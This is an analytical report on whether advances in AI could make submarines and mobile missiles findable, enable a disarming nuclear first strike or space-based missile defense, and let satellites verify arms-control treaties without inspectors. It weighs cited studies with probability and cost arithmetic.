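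Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Stefanick considers it increasingly important for this reason. However, the sound has to travel out and back, so in open water 3 decibels of extra gain multiplies the range by only about 1.2. The submarine can also hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, which gives its commander time to leave.

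Sanchez's conclusion about AI has weaker support than the others because it relies on published research. As with satellite images, secret systems might perform much better than published ones because navies have the best recordings of rival submarines. The secret systems would still need a signal to analyze and sensors close enough to receive it.

### From one submarine to a whole fleet

Stefanick describes a hypothetical search with many assumptions that favor the hunters. Ten US attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers of water near Russia or China. The hunters know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in. They travel at 10 kilometers an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometers, never have a false alarm, and meet no resistance.

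If the five missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would need 63 days to find them all. But a moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it by time t is about 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the 63 days that one complete sweep takes. The chance of finding any one submarine is 63% after 63 days and takes about 180 days to reach 95%. At that point, the chance of having found all five is about 77%.

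A 3-decibel improvement in sonar would shorten those 180 days to about 130 under spherical spreading and 90 under cylindrical spreading. That would be a major gain in a long war but not enough for a surprise attack. Against US submarines spread over 10 million square kilometers, the same ten hunters would need more than a year and a half to have a 95% chance of finding any given boat. Even this generously assumes that they could hear it at 10 kilometers, since Stefanick thinks US missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world.

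After finding the first submarine, a hunter has to follow it while other hunters keep searching. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the hunter must maneuver to work out where the submarine is. Stefanick argues that a hunter can't track a submarine reliably for long unless it is both faster and quieter. US submarines had both advantages over many Soviet boats during the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain a similar lead over Russian or Chinese boats.

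Underwater drones could supply more hunters, but most lack the endurance to follow a submarine for long. A Chinese naval academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers an hour, which would take about 12 days. To follow a submarine for longer, drones would have to take over from one another wherever it went. Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 drones with a signaling range of 10 kilometers, not counting those in transit or under repair. If the range were 20 kilometers, 25,000 would be enough, but the submarine could hear their louder signals more easily.

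Better AI would help a drone navigate and make decisions alone, but it would not remove the limits on communication. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, who calls these limits basic problems of physics. The largest drones have also been slow to arrive. The Orca, which Boeing is building for the US Navy, is about five years late.

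Communication also limits what AI can do with data from many sensors. Software finds faint submarines best when it can combine the raw recordings from every sensor before deciding whether anything is there. Sending that much data underwater is difficult. If each drone processes its own recordings and reports only likely contacts, the messages are much smaller, but signals too faint for any single drone to detect go unreported. Seabed cables solve much of this problem near a friendly coast, but not in the middle of an ocean.

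False alarms also make submarines harder to track. Tracking software links successive detections into a path, and it can link false ones into the path of a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick points out that tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power when false alarms are too dense. A more capable AI model might tolerate more false alarms, but it would still need better or more frequent observations.

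Jones and his Brookings colleague David Victor reached a similar conclusion in September. According to the summary of Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), the AI revolution is real, but physics, for now, leaves the seas far from transparent. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Jones and Victor expect physics to sharply limit AI-driven "kill webs" of connected devices, so stealth will matter more than connectivity.

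To disarm a fleet, the attacker would have to trail every submarine at once, get orders to all the forces trailing them, and strike all the submarines at nearly the same time. If it destroyed them one by one, the rest might have time to launch their missiles.

### How the same technology protects submarines

Stefanick expects measures that protect missile submarines to improve faster than threats to them over the next 20 years. Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines in bastions, areas near home that their own ships, aircraft and sensors defend. A seabed sensor network is easier to install and repair there than to build secretly off another country's coast. Because the owner does not need to hide, it can also use noisy active sonar freely.

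The defenders of a bastion may therefore find an attack submarine before it finds the missile submarine it is hunting. If both searches are random, the chance of this is a / (a + b), where a is the average rate per day at which the defenders find the attack submarine and b is the rate at which it finds the missile submarine. One attack submarine searching a fifth of the bastion in Stefanick's example would need 125 days on average to find the missile submarine. If the seabed sensors needed 25 days on average to find the attack submarine, the defenders would have an 83% chance of succeeding first.

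A missile submarine whose commander suspects a pursuer can also lead it past friendly sensors, which have a good chance of hearing it. Decoys can waste a pursuer's time. For example, the Russian design bureau Rubin has advertised Surrogat, an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometers. Remote-controlled mines are a further danger to pursuers, particularly in shallow water.

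These advantages are strongest in waters the defender controls, and a long war could weaken them. US attack submarines might also wait outside a port and follow a missile submarine as it left, rather than search a whole bastion. Even so, a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began.

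### The case for transparent oceans

Other analysts expect submarines to lose their protection gradually. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* argues that several digital technologies advancing together may make detection more reliable. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether the United States can afford to keep its submarines ahead of improving drones. Fetter and Sankaran warn that emerging technologies could together enable persistent tracking of submarines, even if no single one would be enough.

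A team assembled by the Australian National University made the boldest forecast. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) put the chance that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s at 80%. They imagined a dense network of sensors in space, in the air, on the surface, underwater and on the seabed, which would detect chemical and biological traces as well as sound and feed detailed computer models of the ocean. They concluded that the task of hiding submarines might become "insuperable".

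The 80% figure came from expert judgments rather than a simulation of submarines and sensors. The team identified ten factors, such as progress in batteries and underwater communication, and judged how strongly each would influence the others. Software then combined these judgments with opinions the team drew from 16 publications. The result depends heavily on the weights the team chose. When the team removed progress in stealth from the model, the chance of transparency rose only from 80% to 88%, because stealth already had a limited role in the model.

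The evidence behind the judgments was also thin. One 2015 think-tank report supplied opinions on eight of the ten factors, so errors in it could have affected most of the model. To support a 90% chance that new sensors would detect the next generation of quiet submarines, the team cited a paper about finding sharks from traces of DNA in seawater. That paper provides very little evidence about how quickly a network could locate a moving submarine.

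Bradbury and colleagues are still right that 30 years is a long time. Stefanick looks ahead 20 years "and beyond", and a sensor based on some future discovery could overturn either analysis. Bradbury and colleagues also call the ocean transparent if sensors can detect large objects in it, but such detection would not necessarily let a country track every submarine or destroy them all at once. Norman Friedman, a naval analyst in the same research project, had instead concluded in 2019 that missile submarines were likely to become less vulnerable.

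### China's sensors and the 5% claim

China is building much of the equipment needed to make the ocean transparent. Clark (2025) describes its "Underwater Great Wall", which a state shipbuilder unveiled in 2015, as a combination of seabed hydrophones, drones, buoys and fiber-optic links that monitors chokepoints in the South China Sea. In 2017, Chinese state media announced plans to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. A marine laboratory in Qingdao leads a separate initiative, "Transparent Ocean", to develop satellite lidar that could locate submarines as deep as 500 meters.

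In March, US Navy Rear Admiral Brookes (2026) told a congressional commission that China was building layered surveillance networks to erode American undersea advantages. The networks include a seabed sensor system called the Blue Ocean Information Network. Political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) told the same commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

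Chokepoints suit these networks because a line of sensors can cover them, and a line is far easier to build than a grid. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometers wide. Seabed arrays that could detect a submarine 52 kilometers away would need three sites to cover the strait, while arrays with a range of 5 kilometers would need 25. If AI extended the 5-kilometer range by half, 17 sites would be enough.

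Erickson (2026) finds that China's ability to detect submarines is improving inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, but remains much more limited beyond it. US missile submarines do not have to go inside the chain, because their missiles can reach targets thousands of miles away. China's detection network is therefore a bigger threat to US attack submarines near its coast than to US missile submarines, and it helps China protect its own missile submarines.

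Chinese drones near US ports would be more worrying. Brookes said underwater drones could target submarines as they leave port, when an attacker knows roughly where to wait. The US Navy escorts its missile submarines between port and where they dive. A drone that got past the escorts could record a submarine's sound or alert other forces hunting it, though following it into deep water would be much harder.

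In September 2025, Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, had designed an AI system that could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. The figure came from simulations of a conflict, according to Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines*.

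The simulation assumed that the system would have plenty of data from sonar buoys, underwater microphones, and measurements of water temperature and salinity. Militarnyi's *Submarine Survival Could Drop to 5%* also lists radar. The system used these data to map the underwater environment in real time and decide how to continue the hunt. A helicopter can drop buoys in only a small part of the ocean, so the simulation seems to describe a hunt in which the searchers already have a good idea of where the submarine is.

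A 95% chance of catching a submarine threatens deterrence less if the attacker must first find it. An attacker with a 95% chance of catching each of eight submarines at sea would have a 66% chance of catching them all. If it first had to find each one, and had a 50% chance of doing so, its chance of catching all eight would fall to about 0.3%. The German broadcaster DW warned that the study might be psychological warfare, since a country can gain by convincing an enemy that the enemy's own submarines are helpless.

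Another Chinese team, from the navy and the state shipbuilding industry, reported an AI system that could distinguish real submarines from decoys 92.2% of the time, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI breakthrough helps China detect real submarines*. The system would be useful against an enemy with a few decoys but less useful against one with many. If 5 submarines operated among 50 decoys, and the system were equally accurate with both, it would identify 4 or 5 of the submarines but also mistake about 4 decoys for submarines. The attacker would also need a sensor close enough to examine each object.

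### Large fleets and single boats

Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. The number at sea matters too. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of trailing any given submarine when it wants to strike. If the trails were independent, its chance of trailing every submarine would fall from 30% with one at sea to less than one in 10,000 with eight.

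The chances of trailing each submarine successfully might not be independent. Submarines of the same class have similar machinery, so an AI system that learned to recognize one might also recognize the others. An attacker would still have to put a hunter near each boat.

Britain has four missile submarines and no other means of delivering nuclear weapons. France also has four, but it can deliver them by aircraft too. Britain aims to keep at least one boat at sea at all times, a policy that National Security College's *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent* (2020) covers in a separate chapter. A lone British boat in the Atlantic may be just as hard to find as an American one, but an attacker would need to find and destroy only that one at sea, because it could strike the other three in port.

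A second British boat on patrol would reduce the attacker's chance of trailing every boat on patrol from 30% to 9%, again assuming independence. Keeping two at sea all the time would be difficult with a fleet of four, because boats need repairs and crews need training and rest. In a crisis Britain could try to send out another boat, but an attacker would have a strong reason to watch the port.

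## Could an AI leader disarm a rival, or can the defender keep up?

A country with a large lead in AI would probably be unable to disarm a major nuclear power. It would have to solve several hard problems at once, and some of the solutions, such as thousands of missile interceptors in orbit, would take years to build in full view of the rival. The danger is greater if the lead comes from software that the rival can't see, or if the rival has only a small nuclear force.

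### What a disarming strike requires

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists six requirements for disarming a nuclear rival. The attacker must destroy the rival's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines, do so before the rival can launch on warning, and stop any missiles that survive. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

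If the attacker had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the five military requirements, it would have only a 59% chance of meeting all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). For a 90% chance of meeting all five, it would need about a 98% chance on each.

In practice the chances are not independent. If each requirement has a 90% chance of being met, the overall chance could be as high as 90% if the failures always happened together, or as low as 50% if no two ever did. An intrusion into the rival's command network might reveal where the launchers are and delay the order to retaliate. But a rival that noticed the preparations could disperse its launchers, send more submarines to sea and get ready to launch quickly, which would make most parts of the attack harder at once.

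Missile defense can also make up for a first strike that misses some of the rival's warheads. The more warheads survive, the better the defense has to be.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none of 5 gets through | Chance that none of 80 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 95% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 92% |

One US missile submarine carries about 80 warheads, so missing a single boat could be far worse than missing five launchers with one warhead each.

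The Cold War shows why meeting one requirement is not enough. Lieber and Press write in their Belfer Center policy brief that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. It still faced the Soviet silos. According to Pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a secret 1983 US study suggested that, under generous assumptions, the accurate new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 silos. But a land-based missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which might have given Soviet leaders time to launch their own missiles before the strike hit.

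### Silos and warning time

Missiles launched from submarines can arrive much sooner, but for most of the Cold War they were too inaccurate to destroy silos. Lieber and Press estimate that a US submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, thanks to better missile guidance and knowledge of the submarine's own position.

If each warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a silo, an attacker would need 25 warheads for a 90% chance of destroying one silo, but now it needs only one. If every warhead's success were independent, firing two at each of 200 silos would leave two silos on average, with a 13% chance of leaving none. Firing three at each would raise that chance to 82%.

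Accuracy matters so much because the distance at which a blast destroys a silo grows only with the cube root of its power. Halving the miss distance has about the same effect as making the warhead eight times more powerful. Pimpale estimates that a missile that typically missed by 50 meters could destroy a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead, and that one that typically missed by 10 to 15 meters could do so with 0.3 kilotons. He thinks such small warheads could cut the deaths from an attack on silos from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

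A submarine close to the rival's coast could fire a missile on a low, flat path and hit a target 2,000 kilometers away in about 10 minutes. In that time the rival would have to detect the launch, inform its leaders, reach a decision, send the order and get its missiles clear of the silos. In 2006 Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and respond.

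Their plan for that attack assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets in Russia, not counting submarines at sea or dispersed launchers. The United States had an estimated 1,770 warheads deployed in 2025. Better accuracy would reduce the number needed, but the attacker would also have to bring extra submarines within range without alarming Moscow.

Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because the attacker would have to search only for a few submarines at sea. But leaders seem most likely to consider a disarming strike in a crisis, when the rival has probably begun to disperse its forces.

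### The argument that AI could make it affordable

Pimpale argues that cost has been the main obstacle to meeting these requirements. He measures it with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1, and the side building missiles can always afford to outbuild the defense.

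By the mid-2030s, he expects AI to do most of the design, software, systems integration and paperwork behind military hardware. This work makes up much of the price of satellites and missiles, so the AI leader's costs could fall by a factor of ten while its rival's costs stayed the same. The leader could then afford satellites to search for submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow submarines, and interceptors to stop any missiles it missed. The rival could build more silos and submarines, but each would cost more to build than to neutralize.

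AI is already speeding up some research, most clearly in software. METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, has published an assessment of the acceleration in AI research and development at the company Anthropic in October 2026. Pimpale notes that Anthropic is also training its models on electrical engineering, so AI may be able to do much of the design work he describes before the mid-2030s. But rocket engineers can't test an idea in hours, as software researchers can, because they have to build things and fire them. Pimpale accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace.

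His figures also provide weaker support for a tenfold fall in cost than he suggests. In the accounts he examined from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration made up between 50% and 70% of spending. If AI eliminated all of that, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut production spending by 70% to 80%. Some of that saving is plausible, because component prices also partly reflect research, development and administration. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

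Even a tenfold fall in the interceptor's price would not reverse the cost ratio in Pimpale's example. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and a defender usually needs more than one interceptor per warhead. To illustrate a reversed ratio, Pimpale uses a $100,000 interceptor, one hundredth of the original price.

Ground-based interceptors have a similar problem. Pimpale forecasts that AI could help cut their price from $70 million to about $3 million, but each one sits in a silo that costs $21 million, mostly for labor and materials. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold drop. Storing many interceptors in one place would spread the cost of construction, but it would give the rival a better target.

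Cheaper satellites would not necessarily find submarines either. A laser satellite could search 250 square kilometers an hour, as calculated earlier, so sweeping 10 million square kilometers of ocean once a day would take about 1,700 satellites overhead at all times. Each satellite would spend only about 2% of its time over that area, so the constellation would need roughly 85,000. Clouds would still block much of the view, and a submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour could be 240 kilometers away by the next day.

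The most doubtful assumption is that only the leader's costs would fall. Pimpale puts the US lead over China in AI at about seven months and estimates that building the missile defense would take three to five years. With a lead that short, China would have equally capable AI long before the United States finished. He thinks the lead may widen as AI helps to develop better AI, and the argument depends on this. The argument is more persuasive against Russia, which has no comparable AI industry.

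Pimpale acknowledges that production is difficult. AI may be well suited to designing a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands to a consistent standard depends on knowledge that factory workers and engineers have mostly never written down.

### Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

The United States is already trying to build some of the missile defense that Pimpale's scenario requires. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, would include satellites that ram missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight when their rocket motors are burning. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls these satellites the program's most contentious element.

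The boost phase is an attractive time to intercept a missile because the missile is bright and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The existing US system against long-range missiles tries to hit warheads in space. According to Pimpale, it has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at every warhead would raise the chance of stopping each one to 96%, if the interceptors' failures were independent, but the system would run out after 11 warheads. It would have about a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

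A defense has very little time to intercept a missile in its boost phase. In *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), David Wright, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that a modern solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes. In his calculation, the defense needs about 30 seconds to detect the missile and another 15 to estimate its path. If commanders take 30 seconds to decide, and the interceptor has to hit at least 5 seconds before the motors burn out, the interceptor has 100 seconds to reach the missile.

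The satellites also keep moving, so one that is in the right place now will soon be somewhere else. Wright considers 2,000 satellites, spaced so that each has to cover everything within 500 kilometers. Covering that distance in 100 seconds requires an interceptor to change its speed by 6.6 kilometers a second. The rocket equation gives the mass it needs:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after the burn, Δv is the change in speed and vₑ is the exhaust speed. Because the relationship is exponential, a little more speed takes a lot more fuel. Wright starts with a 30-kilogram vehicle that homes in on the missile. Fuel and tanks for steering bring it to 95 kilograms, and the booster and the satellite that carries it bring the total to about 2,500 kilograms. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had proposed satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms.

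AI might help by speeding up the decision to fire. With no decision time, the interceptor would have 130 seconds, and the satellite would need to weigh only 855 kilograms. But Wright argues that firing so early would waste interceptors on missiles that pose no serious threat. The defense would also have a poor estimate of where to aim, and correcting the interceptor's course in flight would take more fuel.

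Wright's 2,000 satellites could attack only one missile at a time over much of the sky. Keeping at least five interceptors within reach everywhere would take 10,000 satellites. Pimpale assumes that a defender would need even more, with 10,000 interceptors for each missile launched from the same place at once, so stopping ten would take 100,000. But he also assumes a far lower price. The table shows how much his total cost depends on that price if each interceptor weighs a metric ton.

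| Assumptions | Cost of 100,000 interceptors | Cost of launching them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 each and $100 per kilogram to launch (Pimpale's forecast) | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $1 million each (about the 1988 estimate for a similar US plan, adjusted for inflation) and $100 per kilogram | $100 billion | $10 billion | $110 billion |
| $10 million each (Booz Allen's figure for much lighter satellites) and $1,600 per kilogram, about today's price | $1 trillion | $160 billion | $1.16 trillion |

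Satellites in such low orbits last four or five years, so the owner would have to pay for most of this repeatedly and launch at least 20,000 metric tons of replacements a year.

Even at Pimpale's prices, adding a missile should cost the retaliating state much less than stopping it would cost the defender. Each additional missile that the state could fire from the same area at the same moment would require another 10,000 interceptors, or about $2 billion. Wright's smaller number of interceptors would cost $400 million. A lone submarine would be somewhat easier to stop, because it fires about one missile a minute and fresh satellites move into range between launches.

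The rival could build faster-burning missiles too. US Defense Department studies found that a long-range missile could burn out in less than a minute, before Wright's interceptors would leave their satellites. The rival could also use short-range missiles to destroy the satellites about to pass over its launch sites, or launch when a gap in the constellation was overhead.

Golden Dome is still far from this. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) reports that the constellation of orbital interceptors does not yet exist. The program's first large-scale tests focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

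The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion, according to *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Cheaper rockets may not lower the cost much, because analysts say interceptors account for most of it (Albon, 2025, *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*). In November, congressional appropriators released a draft bill that cut deeply into the administration's $17 billion request (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

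The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a missile shield with the fairly limited purpose of stopping strikes on U.S. leadership and attacks by states such as North Korea. Russia and China still have reason to worry, because even a limited shield might stop whatever missiles they had left after an American first strike.

### Why deterrence may survive

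Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction for *Foreign Affairs*, think deterrence will probably hold. Their main argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast is that an attacker must be nearly certain about every part of its rival's force, so the defender only has to maintain some doubt. The defender can often do that without advanced AI, for example by putting netting over roads or driving its launchers faster.

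In his essay, Pimpale expects radar and optical satellites to find launchers in the open, and the defender to respond by covering remote roads with metal mesh and fabric, which would take weeks or months. The attacker might then use satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking through the covers, and the defender could seal the tunnels and filter the air, or switch to electric launchers. The defender can answer each move, but by the end it has built an expensive tunnel network and lost much of the benefit of using cheap trucks on ordinary roads.

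The attacker also can't rehearse the full strike. It can practice following one submarine, but not destroying every submarine, silo and launcher at once. Testing malware on the rival's real command network might look like the start of an attack, so the attacker would have to test it on a model of the network, which would be only as accurate as its intelligence about the real one.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's command system, and also the hardest to assess. A successful intrusion might delay retaliation long enough for other weapons to arrive. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons themselves are simple and not connected to a network, so hackers can't attack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed.

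An attacker that cut off launch orders might still face retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit whether or not the attacker has AI.

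Finally, a leader would have to believe the software. Lalwani asks whether a US president would accept a report that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and then order the attack. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union, but did not use them to disarm it. But advisers who had seen AI succeed at other difficult tasks might be more trusting, and this restraint depends on the judgment of whoever is in office.

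### How AI helps to hide weapons

RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help states deceive as much as it helps them detect. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) summarizes his view that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that makes the battlefield harder to read, which could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

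Decoys are the oldest method, and AI could help design them and move them the way real launchers move. A state can also mislead a sensor more directly, for instance by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker or by changing a vehicle's outline so that software misidentifies it.

A subtler method is to corrupt the data from which a rival's software learns. A state knows that other countries watch its exercises and missile tests, so it can stage them to mislead the software. If its launchers always travel with a distinctive escort truck in peacetime, a rival's software might learn to look for the truck. In a war, the state could leave the truck at home or send it somewhere else. Winter-Levy expects states to use decoys in missile tests in a similar way, to confuse the software that a missile defense would use to pick out real warheads.

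The defender has an advantage because it knows where its weapons are and can test its deceptions against the best software it can obtain. The attacker may discover its mistake only after it has attacked. If there is a 10% chance that the defender has fooled the whole system, the attack has at most a 90% chance of success, however high the software's confidence score for each target.

Deception gets harder as the attacker combines more kinds of sensors. If each of four independent sensors has a 50% chance of exposing a decoy, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. To fool them all, the decoy would need the right shape, heat, weight, radio traffic and daily routine, and might cost nearly as much as a launcher. Geist also claims that some of these search problems may be computationally impossible even for extremely advanced AI, but this is more speculative, and Winter-Levy is reluctant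 to endorse it.

Deception can also weaken deterrence if it works too well. A force deters only if the rival doubts it can destroy that force. Visible decoys create that doubt, but secretly corrupted data might convince the rival that it has found everything, and lead it to attack a force that can still retaliate. A state that relies on deception therefore has a reason to let others know that it is deceiving them, while hiding how.

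### When does finding outrun hiding?

Winter-Levy compares how fast a state turns progress in AI into a military advantage with how fast its rival adapts. If the rival adapts more slowly, it goes through what he calls a window of vulnerability.

Suppose the leader needs four years to build a constellation of interceptors. If the rival notices after one year and needs two years to respond, it is ready a year before the constellation is finished. Now suppose the leader instead develops better software for analyzing data it already collects. The software is in use after six months, but the rival doesn't notice until two years after the work began. If it needs the same two years to respond, it is exposed for three and a half years.

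Hidden progress in software is the most worrying case. But software can only help to find weapons, delay a response or direct an attack. It can't see through rock or stop a missile, and the warheads and interceptors needed to destroy weapons and block retaliation take longer to build and are easier to notice. A secret breakthrough would be most dangerous to a country with a few launchers or a single submarine at sea, because an attacker who found those might not need a missile shield.

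A defender may well adapt slowly. The Soviet navy took years to respond to American success in tracking its submarines. An AI system that went from below human ability to far above it within months would give rivals even less time, although the leader's own armed forces would also need time to test it, change their plans and learn to trust it. The defender can shorten the period in which it is vulnerable by adopting cheap measures before it has proof that it needs them.

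How many of a rival's weapons an attacker needs to find also depends on how much damage the attacker will accept. According to Winter-Levy, most academic strategists think a strike that leaves 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons intact is pointless, while the US government has long sought to limit the damage a nuclear war would do to the country. If a government sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, AI could make a first strike more tempting even if some of the rival's weapons would always survive.

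## Could satellites and AI verify a treaty without inspectors?

Satellites could probably verify limits on silos, submarines and bombers without inspectors, and they would very likely catch a large build-up. Counting the warheads on each missile is much harder and would work only if both countries uncovered their missiles on request. AI would mainly help sort through the images, and could not tell a real warhead from a good decoy. But New START's inspectors did not see everything either, because they checked only a small sample of missiles.

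### How New START inspections worked

New START allowed each country to carry out 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, where inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites, repair facilities and test ranges, where inspectors looked at launchers that were not deployed and confirmed the host's reports that it had converted or eliminated weapons.

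In a Type One inspection at a missile base, the inspectors named the base at short notice, and the host had an hour to lock it down. The inspectors then chose one deployed missile. The host either showed them its front section in the launcher or took the front section to a storage building. The inspectors kept the vehicles and lifting equipment in sight so that nobody could remove a warhead on the way.

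The front section holds the re-entry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. A cover hid their design, so the inspectors counted the bumps under it and compared the total with the number the host had declared. If the host said one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

These procedures had weaknesses. Morić and Korda report that US inspectors saw that the hour before lockdown often gave Russia enough time to drive its mobile launchers out of the base. Russian inspectors disliked the hard covers on US Trident submarine missiles because they suspected that a cover might hide more than eight warheads.

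### Precedents for verifying from a distance

Earlier agreements relied much less on inspectors. In 1962 a US government committee unanimously opposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space, partly because the United States could not detect a warhead in orbit. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), President John F. Kennedy rejected this advice. He questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case and asked what its own surveillance systems could detect. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no verification clause.

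SALT II is the closest precedent for what Morić and Korda want. While the United States and the Soviet Union observed the treaty without ratifying it, they used satellites, intercepted signals and human sources to spot new construction, follow missile tests and assess what the other side had deployed. They also avoided concealment that would have made this monitoring harder.

SALT II's design made it easier to verify without inspectors. It mostly limited things that satellites could see, such as silos and submarines. It also counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them, so nobody had to look inside a particular missile.

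New START's warhead limit was harder to verify from a distance because it depended on the actual number of warheads on each missile. Morić and Korda suggest that a new agreement could return to a counting rule that assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile or bomber.

A counting rule would be simple, but choosing how many warheads to count per missile would be difficult. If negotiators counted three for each of the 400 US Minuteman missiles, which now carry one, the Minutemen would use up 1,200 of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed, leaving 350 for submarines that now carry about 1,000. If they counted one, the United States could add 800 warheads to the Minutemen without any of them counting toward the limit.

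### Opening weapons to satellites

Morić and Korda would first restore New START's limits, data exchanges, notifications and promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites. They would then add cooperative technical means, which are agreed steps by which a state exposes its forces to another's remote sensors. A state would actively help the other side's satellites observe its forces, rather than only staying out of their way as it must under national technical means.

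The inspecting country would choose a silo and a time when its satellite would be overhead, and the host would open the silo's door. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters can show the inside of an open silo, but may not be sharp enough to show whether it holds a missile. A secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch, which President Trump posted in 2019, revealed that US spy satellites have a resolution of 10 centimeters or finer. The host could also help by lighting the silo, painting the missile's cover a distinctive color or putting a radar reflector in an empty silo.

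*Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that open-source researchers discovered 320 Chinese silos in 2021, each able to hold a missile with several warheads. Counting the silos does not show how many are loaded, but satellites could check this if China agreed to open the silo doors.

Between these checks, satellites could watch for missiles being loaded. A study by Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, estimated in 2000 that loading a Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours, so a satellite that passed every six hours would have about two chances to see the work. A resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 meters is enough to show the support vehicles. A country could claim the work was maintenance, but an unusual amount of maintenance would look suspicious.

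Submarine crews would open their missile hatches in port so that satellites could photograph them. Verifying missiles this way may also require sharper images than companies now sell. In one commercial photograph of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or the seals that keep water out.

Bombers would carry codes painted on their wings or fuselage, which an optical satellite could read in clear weather. Inspectors could then check that each bomber was at its declared base. A letter must be roughly five pixels tall to be legible, so at a resolution of 30 centimeters it would have to be about 1.5 meters tall, which would easily fit on a bomber's wing.

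Mobile launchers have less room, so they might carry a simple marking that identifies their base instead of a code for each launcher. The host would park them in the open at agreed times or whenever the inspecting country asked. Crews could cover or remove the markings before going on patrol.

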